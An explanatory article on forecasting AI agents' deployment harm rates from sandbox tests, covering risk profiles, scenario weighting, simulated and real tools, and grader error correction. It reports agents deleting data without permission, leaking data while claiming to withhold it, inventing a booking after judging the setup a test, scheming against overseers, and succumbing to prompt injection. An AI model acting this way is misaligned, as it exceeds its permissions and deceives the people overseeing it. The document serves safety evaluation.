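# Estimating an AI system's risks in a sandbox before deployment, and how far the results carry over

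## What a sandbox estimate of risk is

A sandbox estimate of risk is a forecast of how often an AI system will do harm in real use. The developer makes it before release by running the system many times in a contained imitation of its working conditions and counting what goes wrong. Suppose a company is about to give its engineers a coding agent, an AI model that runs commands and edits files by itself. The company copies its code, databases and storage onto isolated machines, gives the agent 10,000 tasks there, and finds that it deleted data without permission in 12 of them. Next month the engineers will give it perhaps 200,000 real tasks. At the same rate, it would delete data without permission in 240 of them, but that estimate could be far too high or far too low even if the sandbox count is correct.

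The OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most tests developers run before a release give limited evidence on such a question. Some exercises are as large as the coding example. In its September 2026 safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, Sol. This result ranks the two models on the same tasks, but a developer needs more information to estimate how many incidents a month of use will bring.

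### Terms

In computer security, a sandbox restricts an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources. AI evaluators need more than these restrictions. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) define a sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and evidence capture. They divide it into eight parts, which all appear in the coding example: the system under test (the agent), a model of its environment (the copied databases), a boundary (the isolated network), the inputs that the experimenters control (the tasks), monitors (a log of every command), means of intervention (a switch that halts a run), the preserved record, and the risk that remains despite these measures.

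A *sandbox* is a contained, monitored environment that imitates the conditions of real use, so that a system can act without affecting the outside world. Containment and imitation can conflict. For example, cutting off the network makes an agent safer to run but makes its surroundings less like an office where it can download whatever it needs. OpenAI leans towards containment for training and testing. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes restricted privileges, virtual machines and computing clusters with no internet access. It also warns against relying on sandboxing alone, a lesson the company drew in July 2026, when its agents hacked the AI repository Hugging Face during a test.

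A *regulatory sandbox*, by contrast, is a legal arrangement that lets a company try out a product under an authority's supervision, as provided for in the EU's AI Act. It produces approvals, plans and reports, but Singh and colleagues point out that it cannot replace technical validation.

An *episode*, one complete run of the system on one task or conversation, is the usual unit for counting exposure. Williams and colleagues, who study chat, instead count misbehaviour per 100,000 turns. A rate cannot be interpreted without its unit. For example, if an agent issues 50 commands per episode and does harm at most once in an episode, its rate per command is a fiftieth of its rate per episode.

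A *harm event* is an outcome that a written rule, fixed before the runs, counts as harmful. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, gives two examples. In its command-line experiments, harm means an executed violation of a declared sandbox policy. In its airline customer-service experiments, it means an executed change to a booking that breaks the airline's written policy. Both rules count only executed actions, so a bad plan that the agent announces and then drops does not count. The experiments logged about 49,000 episodes, too many to settle doubtful cases by intuition. In the coding example, the rule has to specify whether deleting a temporary file that the agent created counts, and whether a deletion that someone reverses from a backup within the hour does. Different answers might have changed the count from 12 to 3 or 40.

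A *risk profile* is a list of possible harmful outcomes, each with an estimated frequency, a severity and an error range.

### Risk as a list

The idea that risk is a list comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote with nuclear reactors much in mind, and held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each row of the list is a triplet made up of a scenario *sᵢ*, its probability *pᵢ* and a measure of damage *xᵢ*. The risk is the whole set:

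*R* = {⟨*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*⟩}, *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

They thought the common phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading. The product is a legitimate quantity, and TU Delft's engineering textbook *Definition of Risk* gives it as the expected damage for a single scenario before introducing the list. But it can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance. An agent that wipes a scratch file once in a hundred tasks can have the same expected damage as one that destroys the customer database once in ten million, and hardly any company would treat the two alike.

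The error range in a risk profile also goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who separate frequency (the result of repeated trials) from probability (a degree of confidence). Someone betting on the next coin toss needs one number, but someone predicting the percentage of heads in 10,000 tosses needs a curve that spreads confidence over the possible percentages. Next month's deletion rate is also a frequency, so it calls for their fuller definition, which replaces the single *pᵢ* with a distribution over possible frequencies. "We are 90% confident that deletions will not exceed 9 per 10,000 tasks" is a statement in this form.

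They also answer a critic of the US Reactor Safety Study, who had complained that every list is finite and that the worrying dangers are the ones nobody has thought of. They reply by adding a row called "other" and estimating it like the rest, using Bayes' theorem and the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened so far. This helps less with a new AI model than with a reactor. An analyst can combine a reactor's operating record with those of similar plants, but an unreleased model has no operating record. Its developer has sandbox runs and the history of earlier models, and has to argue that both are similar enough to the new model's deployment to count as evidence.

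*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies this tradition to AI systems, using a "risk report card" to collect estimates of likelihood and severity. For unprecedented harms it uses coarse bands, for example an order of magnitude wide, because no failure statistics exist to support a finer number. Sandbox runs can give a more precise estimate if the harm occurs in them, as the 12 deletions did, but the estimate for a harm that never occurred may have to stay a band.

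### The basic formula

For one kind of harm, the frequency in the risk profile is a weighted sum over scenarios:

*r* = Σₛ *wₛ* × *pₛ*

Here *wₛ* is the share of deployment episodes that belong to scenario *s*, and *pₛ* is the probability that an episode in that scenario contains the harm event. The shares add up to 1. Multiplying *r* by the number of episodes in a month gives the expected number of harm events for that month.

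Say the company's 10,000 test tasks fell into three groups, and its records show how often engineers need each kind of work:

| Scenario | Sandbox episodes | Deletions | *pₛ* | Share next month, *wₛ* | *wₛ* × *pₛ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 80% | 0.016% |
| Changing a database | 3,000 | 3 | 0.10% | 15% | 0.015% |
| Freeing disk space | 2,000 | 8 | 0.40% | 5% | 0.020% |

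The sum is 0.051%, or about 5 deletions per 10,000 tasks. In a month of 200,000 tasks, that is roughly 100 deletions, compared with the 240 estimated from the raw count. If the company wants the same agent mostly for housekeeping, with 40% of its tasks freeing disk space and 30% in each of the other groups, the same 12 sandbox deletions give an estimate of about 20 per 10,000 tasks, or nearly 400 in the month.

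The sandbox measures *pₛ* only as it holds inside the sandbox. Whether that value holds outside depends on conditions of transfer, such as whether the real tools and permissions match the imitated ones. The shares and the number of episodes come from other sources, such as logs of an earlier model, a pilot or a sales forecast. Severity also has to come from outside the sandbox, because a copied database has no customers and only people who know the business can judge how much harm losing the real one would do. Deployment simulation, the method of Williams and colleagues, estimates the shares and the probabilities together by running the new model on earlier users' conversations. A developer who writes the tasks by hand has to supply the shares separately. In July 2026, after incidents had led it to pause internal use of a new long-running model, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation is most useful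 when it reflects the distribution and length of real runs.

Scenarios also have to be narrow enough for *pₛ* to be meaningful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries, in which rewording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by multiple orders of magnitude. The experiment used chat queries rather than agent tasks, but it suggests that a result from 2,000 disk-space tasks all worded the same way may not represent the whole group.

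The formula uses rates per episode, but some harms build up across episodes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that must pass *k* milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The agent has probability *p* of passing each milestone and *B* attempts in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is about *Bpᵏ*. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is about (*Bp*)*ᵏ*/*k*!. With four milestones, 100 attempts and a *p* of 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1 in 10 billion if the agent starts over after each failure and about 4 in a million if it keeps its progress. Testing each milestone with single attempts would give the same results in both cases, so the developer has to know whether the agent can save its progress in deployment.

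### Capability, propensity and risk

What a system can do, what it tends to do and how often its use leads to harm are separate questions, and people regularly treat evidence about one as if it settled another.

The first of these is *capability*. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition, under which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The coding agent certainly has the capability to delete a database, since it will do so if someone gives it the credentials and the order. But knowing this is almost no help in forecasting whether it will delete one next month, because every engineer at the company could delete one too.

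*Propensity* is what the system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, define propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour, among them biases and stylistic preferences. The EU's code of practice for AI also names them as something to consider, according to Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The mathematics differs from that of capability. A standard test model has the chance of success rise with ability *θ*, as σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *b* is the difficulty of the item, *a* sets the steepness and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With a propensity, too much and too little can both spoil the task, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

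σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − *θ*))

After rescaling, this gives a hill-shaped curve with an ideal band between the lower limit *b*ₗ and the upper limit *b*ᵤ. For example, an agent that is too ready to delete wipes data that nobody told it to touch, while one that is not ready enough asks about every temporary file until the engineers switch it off.

In experiments on six families of language models, propensities that the team estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The team had used prompts to push the models towards particular levels of mild traits, such as risk aversion or a preference for red over blue. The results support the concept of propensity, but they are far from a test of destructive agents. The team also criticises the usual single propensity score because it depends on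 the benchmark's mix of situations. The figure of 12 in 10,000 has the same problem with the shares *wₛ*, because it is a propensity averaged over whatever tasks the testers chose.

*Risk* also depends on exposure, safeguards and consequences. Kaplan and Garrick compare crossing the ocean in a rowboat with crossing it on the *Queen Elizabeth*. The ocean is the same hazard in both cases, but the ship is a safeguard that makes the risk small. An agent that tries to delete data in 0.4% of disk-space tasks poses little risk of data loss if it has read-only access, but a serious risk if it has administrator rights and the last backup is a week old.

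### Searching for failures and counting them

A test can look for failures or estimate how frequent they are, but one set of runs seldom does both well. Suppose a red team (testers who play the attacker) spends a day on the coding agent and finds a wording that makes it delete data nine times in ten. The team has found a scenario with a *pₛ* of 0.9 but doesn't know its *wₛ*, the share of real tasks that look like it. If that share is one in a million, the scenario adds about one deletion per million tasks. If outsiders can send the wording to the agent whenever they like, they control the share.

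Much published evidence about misbehaving models comes from deliberate searches for misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in an exchange between the two companies, it said it was interested in "propensities for harmful action" and in the most concerning things the models might try, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats its three approaches as answers to different questions: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. According to a Ukrainian news report on the post, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, results from the third approach depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources and do not show how common a fault is in real work.

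Incident reports have the same gap. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* covers a September 2026 disclosure that included 27 instances of models editing the summaries they use to continue their own work. That count can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs in which such an edit could have happened, and OpenAI cautioned that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

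A frequency test, by contrast, can miss rare faults. Ten thousand representative episodes will probably not include a situation that arises once in a million, so the test can come back clean even when the model has a grave fault that a red team would find within hours. A developer therefore wants searches to supply the rows of the risk profile and representative runs to supply the frequencies. Both can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

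### The steps in order

1. Choose the harms, and write the rule that makes an outcome a harm event.
2. List the scenarios, and estimate each one's share of deployment from logs, a pilot or a forecast.
3. Build the sandbox, with tools, permissions and safeguards as close to the real ones as containment allows.
4. Run the episodes, and have a grader (a person, a program or another model) decide which of them contain a harm event.
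5. Compute the rate for each scenario with its error range, and weight the rates by the deployment shares. Harms too rare to appear in the runs need other methods.
6. Look for reasons why the rates might differ in deployment, and correct the estimate or widen its range.
7. Enter frequency, severity and error range in the risk profile, and use it in the release decision.
8. After release, apply the same rule and the same grader to real use, and compare the result with the forecast.

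## Choosing the harms, the scenarios and the environment

The choices a developer makes before the first episode largely determine what a sandbox rate means. Running more episodes narrows the error range, but it doesn't correct for counting the wrong harm or testing situations that real users never encounter.

### The harm rule

A good grading rule leaves little room for disagreement. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents routine office work, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, and checked whether they leaked data. The team, from the AI Safety Institutes of Singapore and Korea, wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task and worded them as facts where it could. One criterion is whether any email disclosed an API key (a password that programs use), rather than "sensitive information", because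 two graders can disagree about what is sensitive.

The rule also has to specify what evidence the grader should use. In one refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, sent them to the customer anyway, and reported that it had withheld them. A grader relying on the agent's report would have recorded a safe run. Baek and colleagues had their grader check what the agent sent.

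Evaluators also have to decide whether to count harmful attempts that fail. The *agent-risk* experiments count only executed actions. *AgentS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with files, browsers and messages, counts a run as unsafe if the records show either a prohibited attempt or its consequence. The choice can change the rate a great deal. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) graded the same runs in two ways. Scripts inspected the final state of files, databases and websites, while a model judge read the whole run and also counted harmful attempts that failed. Both methods gave about 52% for GPT-5, but for o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the scripts gave 32% and the judge 73%. Grader error may explain part of that gap, but an agent that attempts harm and fails would produce the same pattern. Both counts are worth recording, because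 completed harms are the right count for forecasting damage from the agent tested, while attempts give better warning about a more capable successor in the same job.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues calculated these percentages only from tasks in which the agent reached something risky. In roughly 35–49% of the OpenAgentSafety tasks, it got stuck before that, often at a login page. Claude Sonnet 4 was unsafe in 49% of the tasks in which it reached the risky point, but it got stuck early in 40% of tasks, so its unsafe rate across all attempted tasks is about 30%. Either rate can go into a forecast if the deployment share counts the same kind of task, exposed or attempted. But the 30% would rise towards 49% if a later model were better at logging in, even if it behaved the same way at the risky point.

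Some runs should be labelled neither "safe" nor "harmful". Baek and colleagues describe an agent that had to summarise software issues while removing secrets, but read only the titles. The model grader labelled the run safe because the agent never opened the text containing the secrets. A human reviewer preferred "not applicable", because the run had not tested the agent's ability to remove them. AgentS4D also has an "inconclusive" verdict for runs in which missing records or crashed infrastructure prevent a reliable judgement. Without such a verdict, a developer who counts every run with no recorded harm as safe will get a lower measured harm rate when logging fails.

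### Severity

Most published benchmarks are of little help in judging severity. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, of which only two use measures weighted by severity. The rest may give an unnecessary notification the same weight as $10,000 sent to the wrong account. One of the two is ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Four model judges score the severity of each run, and milder runs with scores of 1 or 2 appear in the severity summaries but not in the headline misalignment rate. Moving that cutoff by one point would change the headline rate even if the agents behaved the same way.

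For the coding agent from the first example, three levels might be enough:

- Level 1: engineers restore the data from a backup within an hour.
- Level 2: a team loses a day's work.
- Level 3: customers lose data permanently.

Someone who knows the company's real backups should assign the severity levels before the runs. Otherwise, a team that wants to ship can easily decide, after seeing eight deletions in the disk-space tasks, that they were all minor.

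### The exact system under test

The developer releases the model together with a *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, manages its memory and passes its commands to tools. Zhou, Ke and colleagues tested all 20 combinations of four harnesses and five models on the same 328 cases. Safety varied with the combination, so a result for a model in one harness may not hold in another.

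Small changes to the tools can matter even more. Li and colleagues cite a study in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming (an agent covertly working against its overseers) from 59% to 3%. A test record should therefore list the model version, the full instructions, every tool with its permissions, the memory settings, the time or step limit, and the safeguards.

The last two, the step limit and the safeguards, are easy to overlook. Singapore's team stopped agents after 60 steps and excluded runs that hit the limit, which removed 17 of 180 runs on the six scenarios Korea designed. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing models, but a forecast then misses the long, troubled sessions in which an agent may be most likely to try something drastic. AgentS4D automated the interaction with the harnesses' own permission prompts. In an office, a person answers those prompts, and may refuse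 or click "yes" without looking.

Runs without safeguards measure what the agent tends to do, and turning the safeguards on shows how much still gets through. Suppose the coding agent attempts 40 forbidden deletions in 10,000 episodes, and a monitor blocks 28 of them, leaving the 12 in the original count. If the company later switches the monitor off to save time, it should expect 40 deletions rather than 12. Subtracting the attempts a monitor would block from a safeguards-off count can't safely replace running with the monitor on, because a blocked agent may look for another way to delete the files.

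### Where the scenarios come from

In a *uniform sample* of real use, every past episode is equally likely to be selected. The sample's harm rate estimates the overall rate without separate weights, because common and rare situations appear in roughly their real proportions. But this method requires logs, which record what people asked of an earlier system, and the sample contains very few rare situations.

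Experts can write scenarios for rare situations, including ones that have never happened. Baek and colleagues use 12 such scenarios. Running a scenario repeatedly gives an estimate of its probability of harm, *pₛ*, but not of its share of real use, *wₛ*. The average over the 12 therefore applies only to those scenarios, not to office work in general, however many times the team runs them.

A language model can expand a set of scenarios written by experts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built 80 seed tasks by hand, had GPT-4o vary the social setting and the other characters, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) automates the process further, turning abstract descriptions of risk into scenarios that agents can run. Generated cases help measure how much *pₛ* depends on the details of wording and context. But their number can be misleading, because 356 tasks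 derived from 80 seeds still pose about 80 underlying challenges, and the generating model's tendencies determine which variants are common.

In an *adversarial* case, somebody is trying to cause the harm. All 328 AgentS4D cases contain an attack, which reaches the agent through the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on skill, stored memory or an outside tool. Of 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68.0%) were unsafe, and in 4,344 of those the agent also finished the user's task. The 68.0% is an estimate of how often such attacks succeed once they reach the agent, assuming the attacker prepares one text in advance and can't watch the agent or adapt. A persistent attacker might succeed more often, and attackers also control how often attacks arrive.

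The choice of scenarios can even reverse a comparison between models. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and measured how well the four safety rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Agreement was 0.10, no better than chance. On harmful requests from users, GPT-5.4 scored 0.04 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.74, where 0 is the safest score and 1 the least safe. On hostile instructions planted in the agent's surroundings, GPT-5.4 scored 1.00 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.40. Someone filling in a risk profile therefore can't use a general "safety score" for a model, because the benchmarks don't provide one.

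### Weighting stress scenarios

Stress scenarios become useful for a forecast once they have a weight. Suppose the company writes cases in which the disk is nearly full, a job is about to fail, and the only large files belong to another team. In 500 sandbox episodes the agent deletes the other team's files 100 times, a harm rate of 20%. Logs suggest that 1 in 50,000 real episodes looks like this. The contribution to the overall rate is

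0.20 × (1 / 50,000) = 0.000004,

or 4 harms per million episodes. A million episodes contain about 20 such situations, and the agent does harm in 4 of them.

The three ordinary groups in the earlier table gave a deletion rate of 0.051%, or 510 per million, so the stress scenario's 4 deletions per million add less than 1% to the count. The stress scenario may still deserve most of the attention, because its deletions could cause more total damage if they are level 3 and the ordinary ones are nearly all level 1.

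Writing the cases by hand also saved a lot of computation, because the company would need about 25 million episodes to observe 100 of these harms in a uniform sample.

With 500 episodes, the company knows the 20% to within a few percentage points, but its estimate of the share, 1 in 50,000, might easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At 1 in 5,000, the scenario would add 40 harms per million, and at 1 in 500,000 it would add 0.4. More sandbox runs won't improve the estimate of the share, so the next day of work should go into the logs.

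The scenario needs a definition that someone can apply to logs, such as "disk over 95% full, and the agent can write to another team's folder". "The agent is under pressure" is too vague. The test cases also have to represent everything that fits the definition. If the experts wrote only the most extreme versions they could think of, the 20% is too high for the class as a whole, and multiplying it by the whole class's share of episodes will overstate the risk. The company also has to remove these episodes from the ordinary disk-space group, or it will count them twice.

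### Building the environment

A sandbox needs something to respond to the agent's commands. The developer can install real software in *containers*, isolated packages that hold a program and what it needs to run, and that are easy to reset. A tool simulator, a language model that generates the replies, takes less work to set up. Mock servers, ordinary programs that imitate a real service, fall between the two. If the task involves conversation, a person or a program also has to play the user.

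*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early sandbox in which a language model simulates the tools. The tests covered 36 toolkits, or sets of related tools, in 144 cases, and another model graded the runs. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid real-world failures. According to Li and colleagues, testing this way took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox.

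Multiplying 23.9% by 68.8%, which gives about 16%, is not a reliable way to estimate how often the safest agent would really fail. The 68.8% covers only the failures that ToolEmu found, not those it missed, and because it describes failures in general, it may not hold for that one agent. Ruan and colleagues also selected high-stakes tools, so even a perfectly corrected rate would apply to their cases and not to everyday use.

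*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) added the conversation with a user that ToolEmu left out. Zhou, Kim and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios and had GPT-4o adapt another 111 from earlier datasets, then checked and adjusted those by hand. They ran each scenario with five simulated users who had different profiles. The agent could not see the user's goal, which might be to obtain a controlled medication without proper verification, and the user could not see the agent's tools. GPT-4o played the user, supplied the tool replies and graded the result against a checklist hidden from the agent. The models showed safety risks in 62% of more than 8,000 episodes.

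Those models are old now, but the experiments also showed that results depend heavily on the simulated user. Well-meaning users sometimes helped the agent avoid harm by supplying information it lacked. Malicious users could lead it into harmful actions over several turns. On cases from two of three existing collections of chatbot attacks, GPT-4 Turbo did worse in a longer conversation than when it received a single message. A sandbox with perfect tools and an unusually patient, well-informed user could therefore greatly underestimate the rate of harm.

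Zhou, Kim and colleagues checked the simulation by reviewing 100 episodes. The simulated users were believable in 92% of them, and the tool replies had no critical errors in 94%. That is good enough if the harm rate is 62%, but a serious problem if it is 12 in 10,000, like the coding agent's. At the same error rate, about 600 of the 10,000 episodes would contain a critical tool error, or 50 for every harm event, so someone would have to read each harm event to see whether the simulator had caused it.

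### Environments that run real tools

OpenAgentSafety gives agents a real command line, file system, Python interpreter and browser. The agents work in containers with local copies of websites such as GitLab, which hosts code, and can exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers. Across the seven models tested, a model acting as judge found unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks in which the agent reached the risky point. Testing only malicious requests would have missed the main weakness of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which behaved unsafely in 85.7% of tasks with a well-meaning user and no hostile third party, but in only 30% of those with an openly malicious user.

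*LITMUS* (2026) runs its tests in a full operating system, with the agent OpenClaw running on Ubuntu. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 40.64% of the high-risk operations in that setting. On a real system, test cases that share files or settings have to be kept apart. If the agent deletes a folder that the next case needs, the next result is invalid. AgentS4D starts each run in a fresh container, with invented credentials and with mail, messaging and web services that record what the agent does to them.

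Baek and colleagues came closest to testing agents in live use. Korea's agents posted to a real Slack workspace, where people could read the messages. In a flight-booking task, one agent reported a payment confirmation that had never appeared, then added two flights to a real Google Calendar. The calendar entries were harmless, but the same kind of mistake with a real bank account or a public code repository would have been an incident.

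| Environment | Cost | Breadth | Fidelity | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live services | Access is easy, cleaning up may not be | Only services that tolerate testing | Highest | Mistakes reach real people |
| Real software in containers | High: each task needs installation, data and resets | Software the developer can host | Real errors and side effects, but invented data | Low if the isolation holds |
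| Mock servers | Moderate: someone has to program each tool | One tool at a time | Good for the behaviour someone has programmed | Low |
| Tool simulator | Low | Almost anything, even traffic control systems | Plausible replies that may be wrong or inconsistent | Lowest, since no command is executed |

Published work still rarely uses real tools. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks and classed four as containerised and one as live, while 34 used simpler sandboxes with real or structured tool interfaces.

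### Simulated and real tools compared

Li and colleagues argue that more realistic environments reveal more harm. Part of their evidence is that OpenAgentSafety found rates of unsafe behaviour of 50–86% with innocent requests, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu. This comparison is weak because the 23.9% is for ToolEmu's safest agent, whereas the 50–86% covers seven models, and because the two projects used different tasks and different rules for what counts as harm. Real tools might well produce higher rates, but these figures can't establish that.

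The evaluation by Baek and colleagues comes closer, because institutes in Singapore and Korea ran the same 12 scenarios with the same three models. Singapore used mock or locally installed tools, and Korea used live or locally installed ones. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, Model B was both fully correct and fully safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's environment, but in only 21 of 60 in Korea's. The share of runs that were fully safe, whether or not they were correct, differed less between the environments. For each model and each set of six scenarios, the difference was at most 8 percentage points, which chance could easily produce with 50 to 60 runs in each environment.

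On the Korean scenarios, the share of Model C's safety criteria marked "not applicable" also differed, at 2.5% in Singapore's environment and 19.1% in Korea's. This means the agent more often failed to reach the point where it could leak anything in Korea's environment. Some of this difference may be due to Singapore excluding runs that hit the limit. The institutes also used different limits and connected their simulated users in different ways, so nobody can say how much of any difference came from the tools.

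*MCP-Persona* (2026) studies simulated tools but not harm. It imitates all 14 tools of the office software Lark in code and compares their replies with those of the real tools in 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, the imitation was put into the same state as the real tool. Imitations based on observing the real tools scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity as those based on documentation alone, which tended to return generic error messages where the real server gave a specific code. That could matter for safety, since an agent may stop if it reads "this folder belongs to another team" but try again more forcefully if it reads only "error".

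Fidelity is harder to establish when the simulator is a language model. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator itself, using samples that pair a state and an action with the state and the reply that should follow. A high score would show that the simulator keeps its world consistent, but not that an agent does harm as often in that world as in the real one.

None of these comparisons changes only the tools and counts harm events in both versions, but a developer can run such a comparison on its own system. The coding company could build 50 of its scenarios with simulated tools and again with real software, run the agent repeatedly in each version, and compare the rates of harm events. If the rates differ, it can still use the simulator to search widely for scenarios that look harmful, then rebuild those with real software to estimate *pₛ*. It should also rebuild a random selection of the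 scenarios that looked harmless, to learn which harms the simulator misses.

### Signs of a bad design

Reading a few dozen episodes in full will expose many faults that don't show in the totals. The most basic is a task that nobody could complete. In another run of the flight-booking scenario, the booking site would not open. The agent decided that it could invent a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment", and began adding the flights to the calendar. Real websites fail too, so an impossible task can be a fair test if such tasks occur in deployment and an agent that stops and reports the problem gets credit under the harm rule. Otherwise, a person with the agent's tools and permissions should first show that the task can be completed safely. If every model gets stuck at the same login page, the environment may be at fault.

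Missing information can do similar damage. The agent that leaked the customer's risk flags was following a refund policy that required it to email its supervisor, but it couldn't find an address in the policy. It asked the customer for the address twice and eventually wrote the escalation, including the flags, in its reply to the customer. The leak was real, and a better agent would have avoided it. But the leak rate in that scenario may depend as much on the missing address as on the agent's care with data, so a company with a working staff directory should expect a different rate.

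Contradictory replies are more common when a language model plays the tools or the user. A file the agent has deleted may reappear in the next listing, so the agent deletes it again and the grader counts two harm events. In one of the flight-booking runs, the agent honestly reported that it couldn't find the booking, and the simulated user replied with an invented confirmation number, flight times and price. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user dropped its role and offered to help the agent. Baek and colleagues made the simulated user invent less by giving it more facts about the scenario and telling it to keep to them. Storing the state of files and accounts in an ordinary database, instead of relying on the model's memory, should prevent many contradictions in tool replies.

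Temptations need the most judgement. In one of the Singapore scenarios, a departing employee's handover notes contain passwords, health information and an API key. This is a fair trap because people do leave such things in their notes. An evaluator could instead block every legitimate route to finishing a task, leave an administrator's password in the only readable file, and count how often the agent uses it. This search for failures may find something important, but the resulting *pₛ* applies to a situation whose share of real use may be close to zero, and the agent may recognise the setup as a test.

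The developer can ask the people who run the real system when they last saw the obstacle. If nobody can remember a case, the developer should keep the scenario out of the forecast until it has some evidence of how often the obstacle occurs. It can also remove the obstacle and run the scenario again. If the harm rate falls sharply, as it did in the scheming study when one tool was removed, the forecast depends on how often real users will meet that obstacle.

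## From graded runs to a rate with an error range

When the runs end, a grader decides which of the thousands of transcripts contain a harm event. The share it flags is the raw rate. That rate can be misleading because the grader makes mistakes, because few transcripts are flagged, or because many of the runs effectively repeat the same test. If the harm is rare, the grader's mistakes alone can double the measured rate or leave most harm events uncounted.

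### Graders and how to check them

The simplest grader is a *state check*, a script that inspects the environment after the run, for example to see whether a folder still exists. It doesn't rely on the agent's own account and gives the same verdict every time, but it misses anything its author didn't think to inspect. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested graders on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with patients' records, by planting clinical errors in runs known to be correct. This produced 416 faulty runs. In 38 of them the agent skipped a laboratory check, and the benchmark's own grader passed all 38.

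Planting known errors is a good way to test any grader, because the right answer is already known. An engineer at the coding company could delete folders by hand in 50 copies of the sandbox and see how many deletions the script reports. But people can only plant errors they have thought of, so the test may overestimate how well the grader catches harms that nobody foresaw.

Human reviewers can notice such harms, but they often disagree. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two people independently labelled each of 160 agent runs safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 128 (80%). The model grader, GPT-5.4, matched 109 of those 128 labels (85.2%). The other 32 runs had no agreed label to compare it with. Disagreement on a fifth of the runs may be tolerable when half of them are unsafe, but it would hide the rate of a harm that occurs once in a thousand runs. Before a developer can validate a model grader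 for such a rare harm, it needs a more precise rule for what counts as harm and a procedure for settling disputes.

Model graders often score better on small questions than on whole runs. In Singapore's part of the office-work tests, Baek and colleagues found that the model grader and a human agreed on 99.3% of the yes-or-no criteria but on only 91.7% of complete runs. Disagreement on one criterion is enough to make them disagree on the run. If each run had 12 criteria and errors were independent, 99.3% agreement per criterion would give 0.993¹², or about 92%, agreement per run. If the forecast counts harmful episodes, the relevant figure is the agreement on complete runs.

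A grader's accuracy also depends on what it gets to read. Ghafouri gave the faulty clinical runs to six open-weight models. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Access to the clinical evidence made them much more reliable. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported clinical values by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. MedGemma, a medical model, did worse than the general-purpose model and was the only grader to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. The best results came from combining model graders with a rule-based checker that had the full patient record, which caught 97% of the planted errors.

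Vijayvargiya and colleagues also recommend using rule-based checks alongside a model grader. Their grader sometimes rated a run as safe even though a script had detected a leaked document, mostly in tasks about security and credentials.

### Correcting the raw rate

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless runs that it passes. If the true harm rate is *r*, the flagged rate *f* consists of the harms it catches and the harmless runs it flags by mistake:

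*f* = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model graders:

*r* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

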